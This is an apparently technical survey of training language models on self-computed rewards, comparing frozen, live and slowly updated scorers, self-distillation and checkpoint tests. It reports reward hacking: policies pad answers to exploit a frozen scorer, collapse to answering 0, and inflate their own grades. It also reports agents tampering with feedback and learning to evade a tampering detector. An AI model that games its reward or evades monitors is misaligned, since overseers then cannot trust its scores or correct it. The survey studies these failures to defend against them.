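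RLP's results are good despite the redundant baseline. RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After identical further training, the scores were 42.5% with RLP and 39.9% with ordinary training. A 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score rose from 42.8% to 61.3% with RLP, although its AMC 2023 score, measured before the further training, fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. He et al. classify RLP's reward as external because the truth comes from the text, although the trained model still computes the probability.

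### Answering from the reasoning alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, hide the question when the model predicts the answer, so the reasoning has to contain any information the model needs. They base the reward on $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid z)$, which leaves out the question $x$. In the earlier example, the model could no longer recognise the question and recall its answer after writing its reasoning.

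Their method follows both gradient terms, and they also tested it without the scorer term. This gives a direct measurement of what the scorer term does when the target comes from outside:

| Task | Before training | Both terms | Choice term only | Both terms, question visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 68.7% |
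| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 97.0% |

The scorer term raised scores on four of the five tasks but lowered the GSM8K score by about five points. When the reward was self-certainty, following the scorer term made accuracy collapse, so the outside target makes a large difference. Hiding the question lowered scores only slightly, except on MMLU and GSM8K. The method also subtracts a frozen baseline, which cancels, as in RLP, because each batch contains copies of a single question.

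Viteri and colleagues tested whether the model relied on its reasoning by deleting or garbling parts of it. On ARC-Challenge, the model that answered from the reasoning alone lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the one that had access to the question. The gap was smaller on three other tasks and slightly reversed on addition. Part of the gap follows from the setup, since the second model can still use the question when the reasoning is damaged.

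Hiding the question also leaves a loophole, because the model could work out or recall the answer while reading the question, write it into the reasoning, and copy it afterwards. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. They found that reasoning from Llama also helped Mistral, Phi and the much older GPT-2 predict the answers, which makes it unlikely that the reasoning contains a secret code. But text that simply states the answer could also help GPT-2.

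### A teacher that has seen the answer

A probability reward gives one number for a whole piece of reasoning, while self-distillation uses outside information to guide every token. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question, and the teacher also receives *privileged information*, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available in training but not at test time, such as a worked solution. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's.

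Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the teacher feedback $f$, such as an error message from running the student's program or a correct solution from another attempt. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\text{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

where sg (stop-gradient) holds the teacher constant. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher, having seen the error, gives it 0.2, the update makes that token less likely. Without sg, the loss could also fall because the teacher moved towards 0.8, which would mean learning to ignore the feedback.

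The teacher still changes after each update, since it uses the student's parameters. Hübotter and colleagues found training more stable when the teacher was a moving average of the student or a blend of the current and original teachers. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the blend is the best teacher within a set distance of the original, and treats the moving average as a substitute that avoids an extra pass through the original model. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) lists other designs, in which developers freeze the teacher or train the informed and uninformed versions together.

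On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO. On science and tool-use tasks, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Self-distillation's answers were up to 11 times shorter, but GRPO did better in biology. The science and tool-use scores are the highest each run reached within a time limit, so they wouldn't reflect a later decline.

Shorter answers can be a warning sign. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* cites work that attributed a drop in performance to the student expressing less uncertainty when its teacher had rich information. A teacher that is given the solution has little need to write "wait" and check its work, but the student may still need to.

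This can happen even with a frozen teacher. Suppose the student can start with method A, start with method B, or pause to check which one applies. Each method is right for half the questions, and the student has no information about which is right until it checks. The teacher has that information from the start, so it gives the right method a probability of 0.95, the wrong one 0.03 and checking 0.02. The student's loss is lowest when its probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities when A is right and when B is right. This gives each method about 0.47 and checking about 0.06, so the student learns to usually guess a method without checking.

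The choice of privileged information therefore matters, as does how the teacher changes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, ranks the bare final answer as the riskiest kind. It also reports that the same information can help instruction-tuned models but harm models that already reason at length. Some methods use no outside information. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) mentions teachers that read a solution chosen by majority vote among the model's own answers. If the vote is wrong, the teacher steers the student towards the wrong answer at every token.

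## Freezing, updating and anchoring the scorer

A developer can keep training from changing the scorer by freezing it, which means computing every score with a saved copy of the original model. A given output then always earns the same reward, which rules out scorer shift. But when Zhao and colleagues tried this with self-certainty, the frozen scorer did worse than one that was updated during training.

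### How a policy exploited a frozen scorer

The test used Intuitor with smaller batches than usual (224 solutions per update). One run took its scores from the frozen base model and the other from the policy itself. Around the 100th update, the policy in the frozen-scorer run began adding an already-solved problem to the end of its answers. Its outputs became much longer and its validation accuracy collapsed. The run in which the policy scored itself stayed stable.

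The trick works because padding a solution with predictable text raises its average self-certainty. Suppose a 300-token solution scores 20, and the model adds 300 tokens of a worked problem that score 26, raising the average to 23. With a frozen scorer, the gain stays at 3 points, and every update makes padding more common. With a live scorer, training also makes the model more certain about ordinary solutions. If they now score 25 and the added text scores only 27, padding gains just 1 point, which ordinary differences between solutions can easily outweigh. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but it would explain why the model didn't learn to pad its solutions with the live scorer.

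Freezing the scorer prevents reward tampering, because the policy can no longer change how it is scored. Reward hacking is still a risk, since training can lead the policy to exploit the scorer's weak points at any time during the run.

Live scorers don't reliably prevent the same trick. Qwen2.5-7B's habit of starting on an unrelated problem grew stronger under a live scorer until Zhao and colleagues changed the settings. Live scorers also fail in longer runs, as they did in He and colleagues' majority-vote experiments. Zhao and colleagues expect larger runs to need periodic scorer updates or a mix of frozen and live scoring.

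Separate scorers also become outdated. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained against a frozen reward model fell from 58% to below 52% on MATH500 at around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%, barely above the frozen run's best result. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains agents with a critic that comments on their attempts, and freezing the critic lowered final performance in all four environments. In a simulated online shop, the frozen critic seemed effective at first, but its style of criticism didn't suit the agent's later, subtler mistakes.

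There are still reasonable arguments for freezing the scorer. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains chemistry models, freezes its scorer because a changing reward makes it harder to tell which actions deserve credit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside grounding can end up relying on the same shortcuts. Most of the designs below try to combine some of the benefits of freezing and updating.

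### A slowly updated teacher

Freezing is less dangerous if the scorer never reads the policy's reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had a teacher model answer each question eight times and rewarded the policy for matching the teacher's majority answer. If the teacher is the frozen original model, its majority answers are in effect an answer key with some mistakes. The policy can learn those mistakes, but padding its solutions won't raise its reward.

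The drawback is that the key never improves, so Zhang and colleagues let the teacher follow the policy slowly. At each step, the teacher's parameters move about 1% of the way towards the policy's at the start of training and about 0.01% at the end. After 300 steps, the original model still has a weight of just under a quarter in the teacher, and most of the movement happens in the first half.

They trained two models on DAPO-14k, the English part of the problem set that He and colleagues used:

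| Source of the rewarded answer | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live policy's vote | 78.6% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 17.6% |
| Frozen teacher's vote | 78.0% | 51.7% | 45.0% | 17.9% |
| Slowly updated teacher's vote | 80.6% | 54.4% | 49.8% | 19.7% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 61.8% | 49.4% | 25.9% |

Vote accuracy helps explain these results. It rose steadily with the slow teacher and stayed nearly flat with the frozen one. With the live vote, it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, so the scores in the first row presumably come from before that drop.

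However, a delay adds no outside information. If the policy settles on a shared wrong answer, a teacher that keeps following it will eventually vote for that answer too. The schedule reduces this risk partly by making the updates very small. At 0.01% per step, the teacher would need about 7,000 steps to cover half the distance to a fixed policy. The slow teacher looks like the best of the label-free designs here, but runs of a few hundred steps can't show how it would behave over thousands.

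### Voting across two wordings of a question

Zhang and colleagues' other method still takes votes from the model being trained, but asks it every question in two wordings, the second written by Qwen3-32B. The majority answer to each wording is used to grade answers to the other, so an answer that is common only because of a quirk in one wording receives less reward.

After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% on MATH500 with this cross-check, 80.2% with both wordings but no cross-check, and 79.8% with the original wording alone. The gain is small, and the method still collapsed on DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions in MATH may be better suited to varied rewording.

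Rewording also has a more basic limit, because a model that answers 0 to everything gives the same answer to both wordings and earns the full reward. The plain majority-vote model had learned to answer 0, even on a problem that it had worked out correctly. Combining the two wordings with the slow teacher raised Qwen3-8B-Base to 81.6% on MATH500 after training on DAPO-14k but lowered Llama to 48.6%.

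### What a KL penalty protects

The KL penalty constrains the policy, not the scorer. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with four penalty weights. Accuracy on MATH500 ranged only from 59.8% to 61.8%. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 8.1% without a penalty, 9.0% at a weight of 0.0001, 15.3% at 0.005 and 13.0% at 0.01. The untrained model scored 9.3%, so training without a penalty made it slightly worse at writing programs.

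This pattern makes sense because the run trained only on mathematics, so only the penalty protected the model's other abilities. But the penalty discourages every departure from the original model, whether it improves an answer or makes the model more confident in a mistake. It also delayed the collapse only briefly in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs.

### Decoupled approval

When a model grades its own work, a developer can stop using the grade as the reward. Doing so reduced the grade inflation that Africa and Ting measured, but the reward then has to come from somewhere else. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers the harder case in which the agent can influence every available source of feedback.

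Their method separates the action that the agent takes from the action that the supervisor judges. In each state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. The supervisor's approval is $\delta(s,k)$, but carrying out $a$ may lead to a state $s'$ that adds an error $c_{s'}$ to what the agent receives. The update uses only the judged action:

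$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Since $a$ and $k$ are independent, the error's average contribution is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

It vanishes for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias a policy gradient. Suppose the correct approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering also adds 10 to the reading. An ordinary agent gets a reading of 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, the average error is 5 whichever action it asks about. Its average reading is then 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to work.

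Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two physical blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can corrupt it by pushing them:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
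| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. These agents maximise approval one step at a time, so they have no incentive to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling accounts for the fall from 18% to 6%, which matches the result for the agent that could not tamper with its reward and so had no incentive to move the blocks.

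The detector's failure matters for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by monitoring. When the researchers tested the detector on an unseen standard agent, it fired in 98% of episodes. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The proof requires the error to be the same whichever action the agent asks about. A self-grader that becomes more lenient about everything meets this condition, but GRPO already removes an equal rise in every score. Confidence rewards don't meet it, because their error depends on which answer is being scored. In the earlier two-answer example, training raises the wrong answer's score and lowers the right one's. Decoupled approval also needs a supervisor whose approval is initially accurate, and in these experiments the approval came from a network that had learned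 from the true rewards. The method protects good feedback from an agent that can corrupt it, but can't supply such feedback to a model that has only its own scores.

### Recalibrating against real outcomes

A scorer can also change in response to facts rather than to the policy. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how developers train other language models. Testing one proposal experimentally on a model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 GPU-hours, or roughly $640 at the paper's prices. A second model, GPT-6-sol, therefore predicts each proposal's gain from the records of real experiments in its prompt.

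The predictor's parameters never change, but its records can. It started with 100 records. After steps 16, 40 and 64 of the main 96-step run, the researchers carried out the current policy's most highly rated proposals and added the results, for a total of 200 real experiments. For a closer comparison, they extended training to 128 steps with a fourth recalibration and also ran a version that kept its original records throughout. They then checked the predictions against real results on held-out tasks:

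| Measure | Original records, early | Original records, step 128 | Recalibrated, over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between predicted and real advantages | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Pairs of proposals ranked correctly | 72% | 37% | 61% to 69% |

By the end, the static predictor was less accurate than chance. This can happen because training searches for proposals the predictor rates highly, and these increasingly include the ones it overrates most. For example, the original predictor predicted that an optimiser change for a model family called NanoChat would help, but the change did harm. The policy trained on those predictions raised NanoChat's share of its training proposals from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other run, the first recalibration included the real result, and the share fell to 8%.

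The two runs produced different proposals, so part of the gap could come from the proposals rather than the records. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the recalibrated run's proposals at step 96 with both sets of records. The original records ranked 46% of pairs correctly, and the updated ones ranked 61% correctly.

The choice of proposals to test also mattered. Testing the most highly rated ones produced a final policy that improved the target models by an average of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 10.84 when testing random proposals from the current policy. Adding 100 random records at the start and never updating them gave 14.76, so fresh data isn't automatically better than old data. When only some outputs can be checked, it seems best to check the ones the scorer rates highest, since training is about to reinforce those.

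GPT-6-sol is a separate model, so the experiment concerns stale scorers in general rather than self-computed signals. A self-scoring model has the added problem that its scorer keeps changing between recalibrations.

A policy may also stay damaged after developers correct its scorer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds in which developers retrain a reward model on new human feedback and then optimise the policy again. Exploitation of the reward model tended to decline from round to round. But the results also depended on which policy each round started from, and with several choices of starting policy, training often failed to recover from early damage. A developer who repairs a scorer should therefore consider returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint.

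### What different outside references cost

A frozen copy of the model counts as an outside reference, but its judgments are no more accurate than the model's were at the start of training. A useful reference must be correct, and the model must be unable to influence it. The main options require very different amounts of resources to achieve this.

Running a program takes little compute and gives the same result however capable the policy becomes. He et al. make this argument for compilers and for Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs. The argument holds for the checking itself, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input.

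Proof checkers have a similar gap between the informal problem and the formal statement. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the model's votes to choose a candidate answer and accepts it only if it has a Lean proof. One component translates the question and answer into Lean, another checks that the translation kept the meaning, and a third writes the proof. Lean's kernel guarantees only that the proof is valid. If the translation turns a false answer into a different statement that is true, and the second component misses the change, a valid proof will lead the system to accept the false answer.

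*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) shows how much work it can take to address this gap. Its system proved all 1,325 theorems for 1,007 programming problems, and the researchers rechecked every proof. They still had to check the restated specifications against test suites, or review them where no suite applied, and run the translated programs on 19,555 test cases.

A developer can use and reuse labelled answers for any question with a known answer, though a model that trains on them repeatedly may memorise them. They can also help calibrate a cheaper scorer. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to turn a judge's scores into ranges that show how uncertain they are. If the judge's scores on the sample are usually within 0.2 of the correct score, a score of 0.7 becomes a range from 0.5 to 0.9. This requires the judge's error to stay about the same size while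 the policy changes. It didn't in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so the sample would need regular additions from the current policy.

Human review can be used on the widest range of tasks, including essays and long projects. But it is slow, its cost per output does not fall with volume, and reviewers can reward work that only looks right. When a model grades itself, human reviewers may be most useful for checking the outputs it grades highest.

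Real examples can serve as a reference even when nobody has labelled anything as right or wrong. *CoRe* (2026) trains a video generator together with its reward model. When the generator had to reach a fixed score of 0.9, its videos became more static, and a measure of movement fell from 68.1 to 56.9. The reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and was always under pressure to score higher. *CoRe* then required each generated video only to score as high as a matching real one. This removed the pressure on 44% of steps, and the movement measure stayed at 69.4.

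### How much outside information is enough

Some results suggest that a small number of true labels or real experiments can help a lot. *TraPO* (2025) combines labelled problems with majority votes on unlabelled ones, and keeps the votes on problems where the model's learning resembles its learning on the labelled problems. With labels for 10% of the data, it performed nearly as well as fully supervised training. In Lin and colleagues' main run, the policy wrote roughly 24,600 proposals, and the 200 real experiments amounted to less than 1% of that number.

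A simple calculation shows why no fixed percentage is safe. Suppose a share $f$ of the problems have true labels and the rest use majority votes. An honest policy has accuracy $p$, and on average a share $q$ of its samples agree with the majority. A collapsed policy answers 0 to everything, which earns 1 on every unlabelled problem and, let us say, nothing on the labelled ones. The honest policy has the higher average reward if

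$$f\,p + (1-f)\,q > 1-f, \qquad\text{or}\qquad f > \frac{1-q}{1-q+p}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.7$, the developer needs labels for more than a third of the problems to make the honest policy earn more than the collapsed one. With labels for only 10%, the honest policy earns 0.69 and the collapsed one 0.90. If agreement is already at 0.95, labels for about 8% are enough, because collapsing can raise agreement only slightly.

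Training moves in small steps, so it may never reach the collapsed policy even when that policy would score better. Filtering out unreliable votes, as *TraPO* does, also changes the calculation. But the calculation still shows that mixing in a few labels doesn't by itself remove the incentive to collapse, and that hard problems, where the samples disagree most, need the most labels.

Choosing the right problems to label reduces the number of labels needed. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that an ideal selection rule substantially reduced collapse in majority-vote training. However, the rule needs the true answers to choose problems, and every method in the comparison picked only from problems where the vote was wrong. The result shows what good selection could achieve, but it doesn't give developers a method they can use today.

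When no outside reference exists, the remaining options mostly limit the damage. A developer can train briefly, use a small set of problems, keep the slow teacher and the KL penalty, and stop if output lengths jump or one answer starts winning votes on unrelated problems. The developer may also be able to train on a related task that is easier to check and hope the skill carries over. None of these measures can catch a model that is consistently and confidently wrong.

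### Tests for a training run

A developer with a copy of the original model and a few hundred labels can run four useful tests at each checkpoint:

| Test | Needs labels | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore a fixed set of outputs | No | Any change in how the scorer treats those outputs | Whether the change is an improvement, and new outputs that exploit an unchanged scorer |
| Score new outputs with an old scorer | No | A rise in reward that comes only from the scorer | New outputs that exploit the old scorer too |
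| Measure accuracy on a labelled sample | Yes | A real fall in performance on similar tasks | The cause, small changes, and failures on other kinds of task |
| Check whether the reward ranks right outputs above wrong ones on labelled prompts | Yes | A reward that no longer tracks correctness | Prompts where every output is right or every output is wrong |

Inflation doesn't always raise the scores of fixed outputs when the developer rescores them. If the reward is log-probability and the original model produced the outputs, their average score on a large enough sample can only fall or stay level, because no other model can give them a higher average log-probability than the model that produced them. In the example where the wrong answer's probability goes from 0.6 to 0.8, the training reward rises from −0.67 to −0.50, while the rescored average falls from −0.67 to −0.78. The developer should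 look for change in either direction, and for changes in how the outputs rank.

Scoring new outputs with the old scorer shows how much of the rise in reward comes from changes in the model's behaviour. This check would have exposed a run in which only the scorer had changed, but not the problem with Zhou's self-grading model, whose wrong answers also scored higher with the original judge. In Zhao and colleagues' frozen run, the old scorer was the training reward, so the score would have looked good while accuracy collapsed.

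A fixed labelled benchmark for the judge has the same blind spot. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a problem-setter, a solver and a judge together, and tests the judge after every round on RM-Bench, a collection of labelled comparisons. The judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain, 3.70 points, on chat. This is good evidence that the judge didn't deteriorate in general. But the benchmark's answers don't come from the current solver, which is trained to score well with this judge. The ranking test avoids the problem by using the current policy's outputs. It also measures what matters most for GRPO, which learns only from reward differences within a group.

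A larger labelled sample can reveal smaller failures. A few dozen questions would be enough to show a collapse to zero, but a fall from 58% to 52%, like the one in *Cooper*, is harder to detect. With 200 new questions at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a 6-point fall could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the fall would stand out. Asking the same questions every time usually makes the comparison more precise, but a developer who also uses them to choose settings and checkpoints will gradually overfit to them. A second labelled set is therefore useful if it isn't used for any decision until the end.
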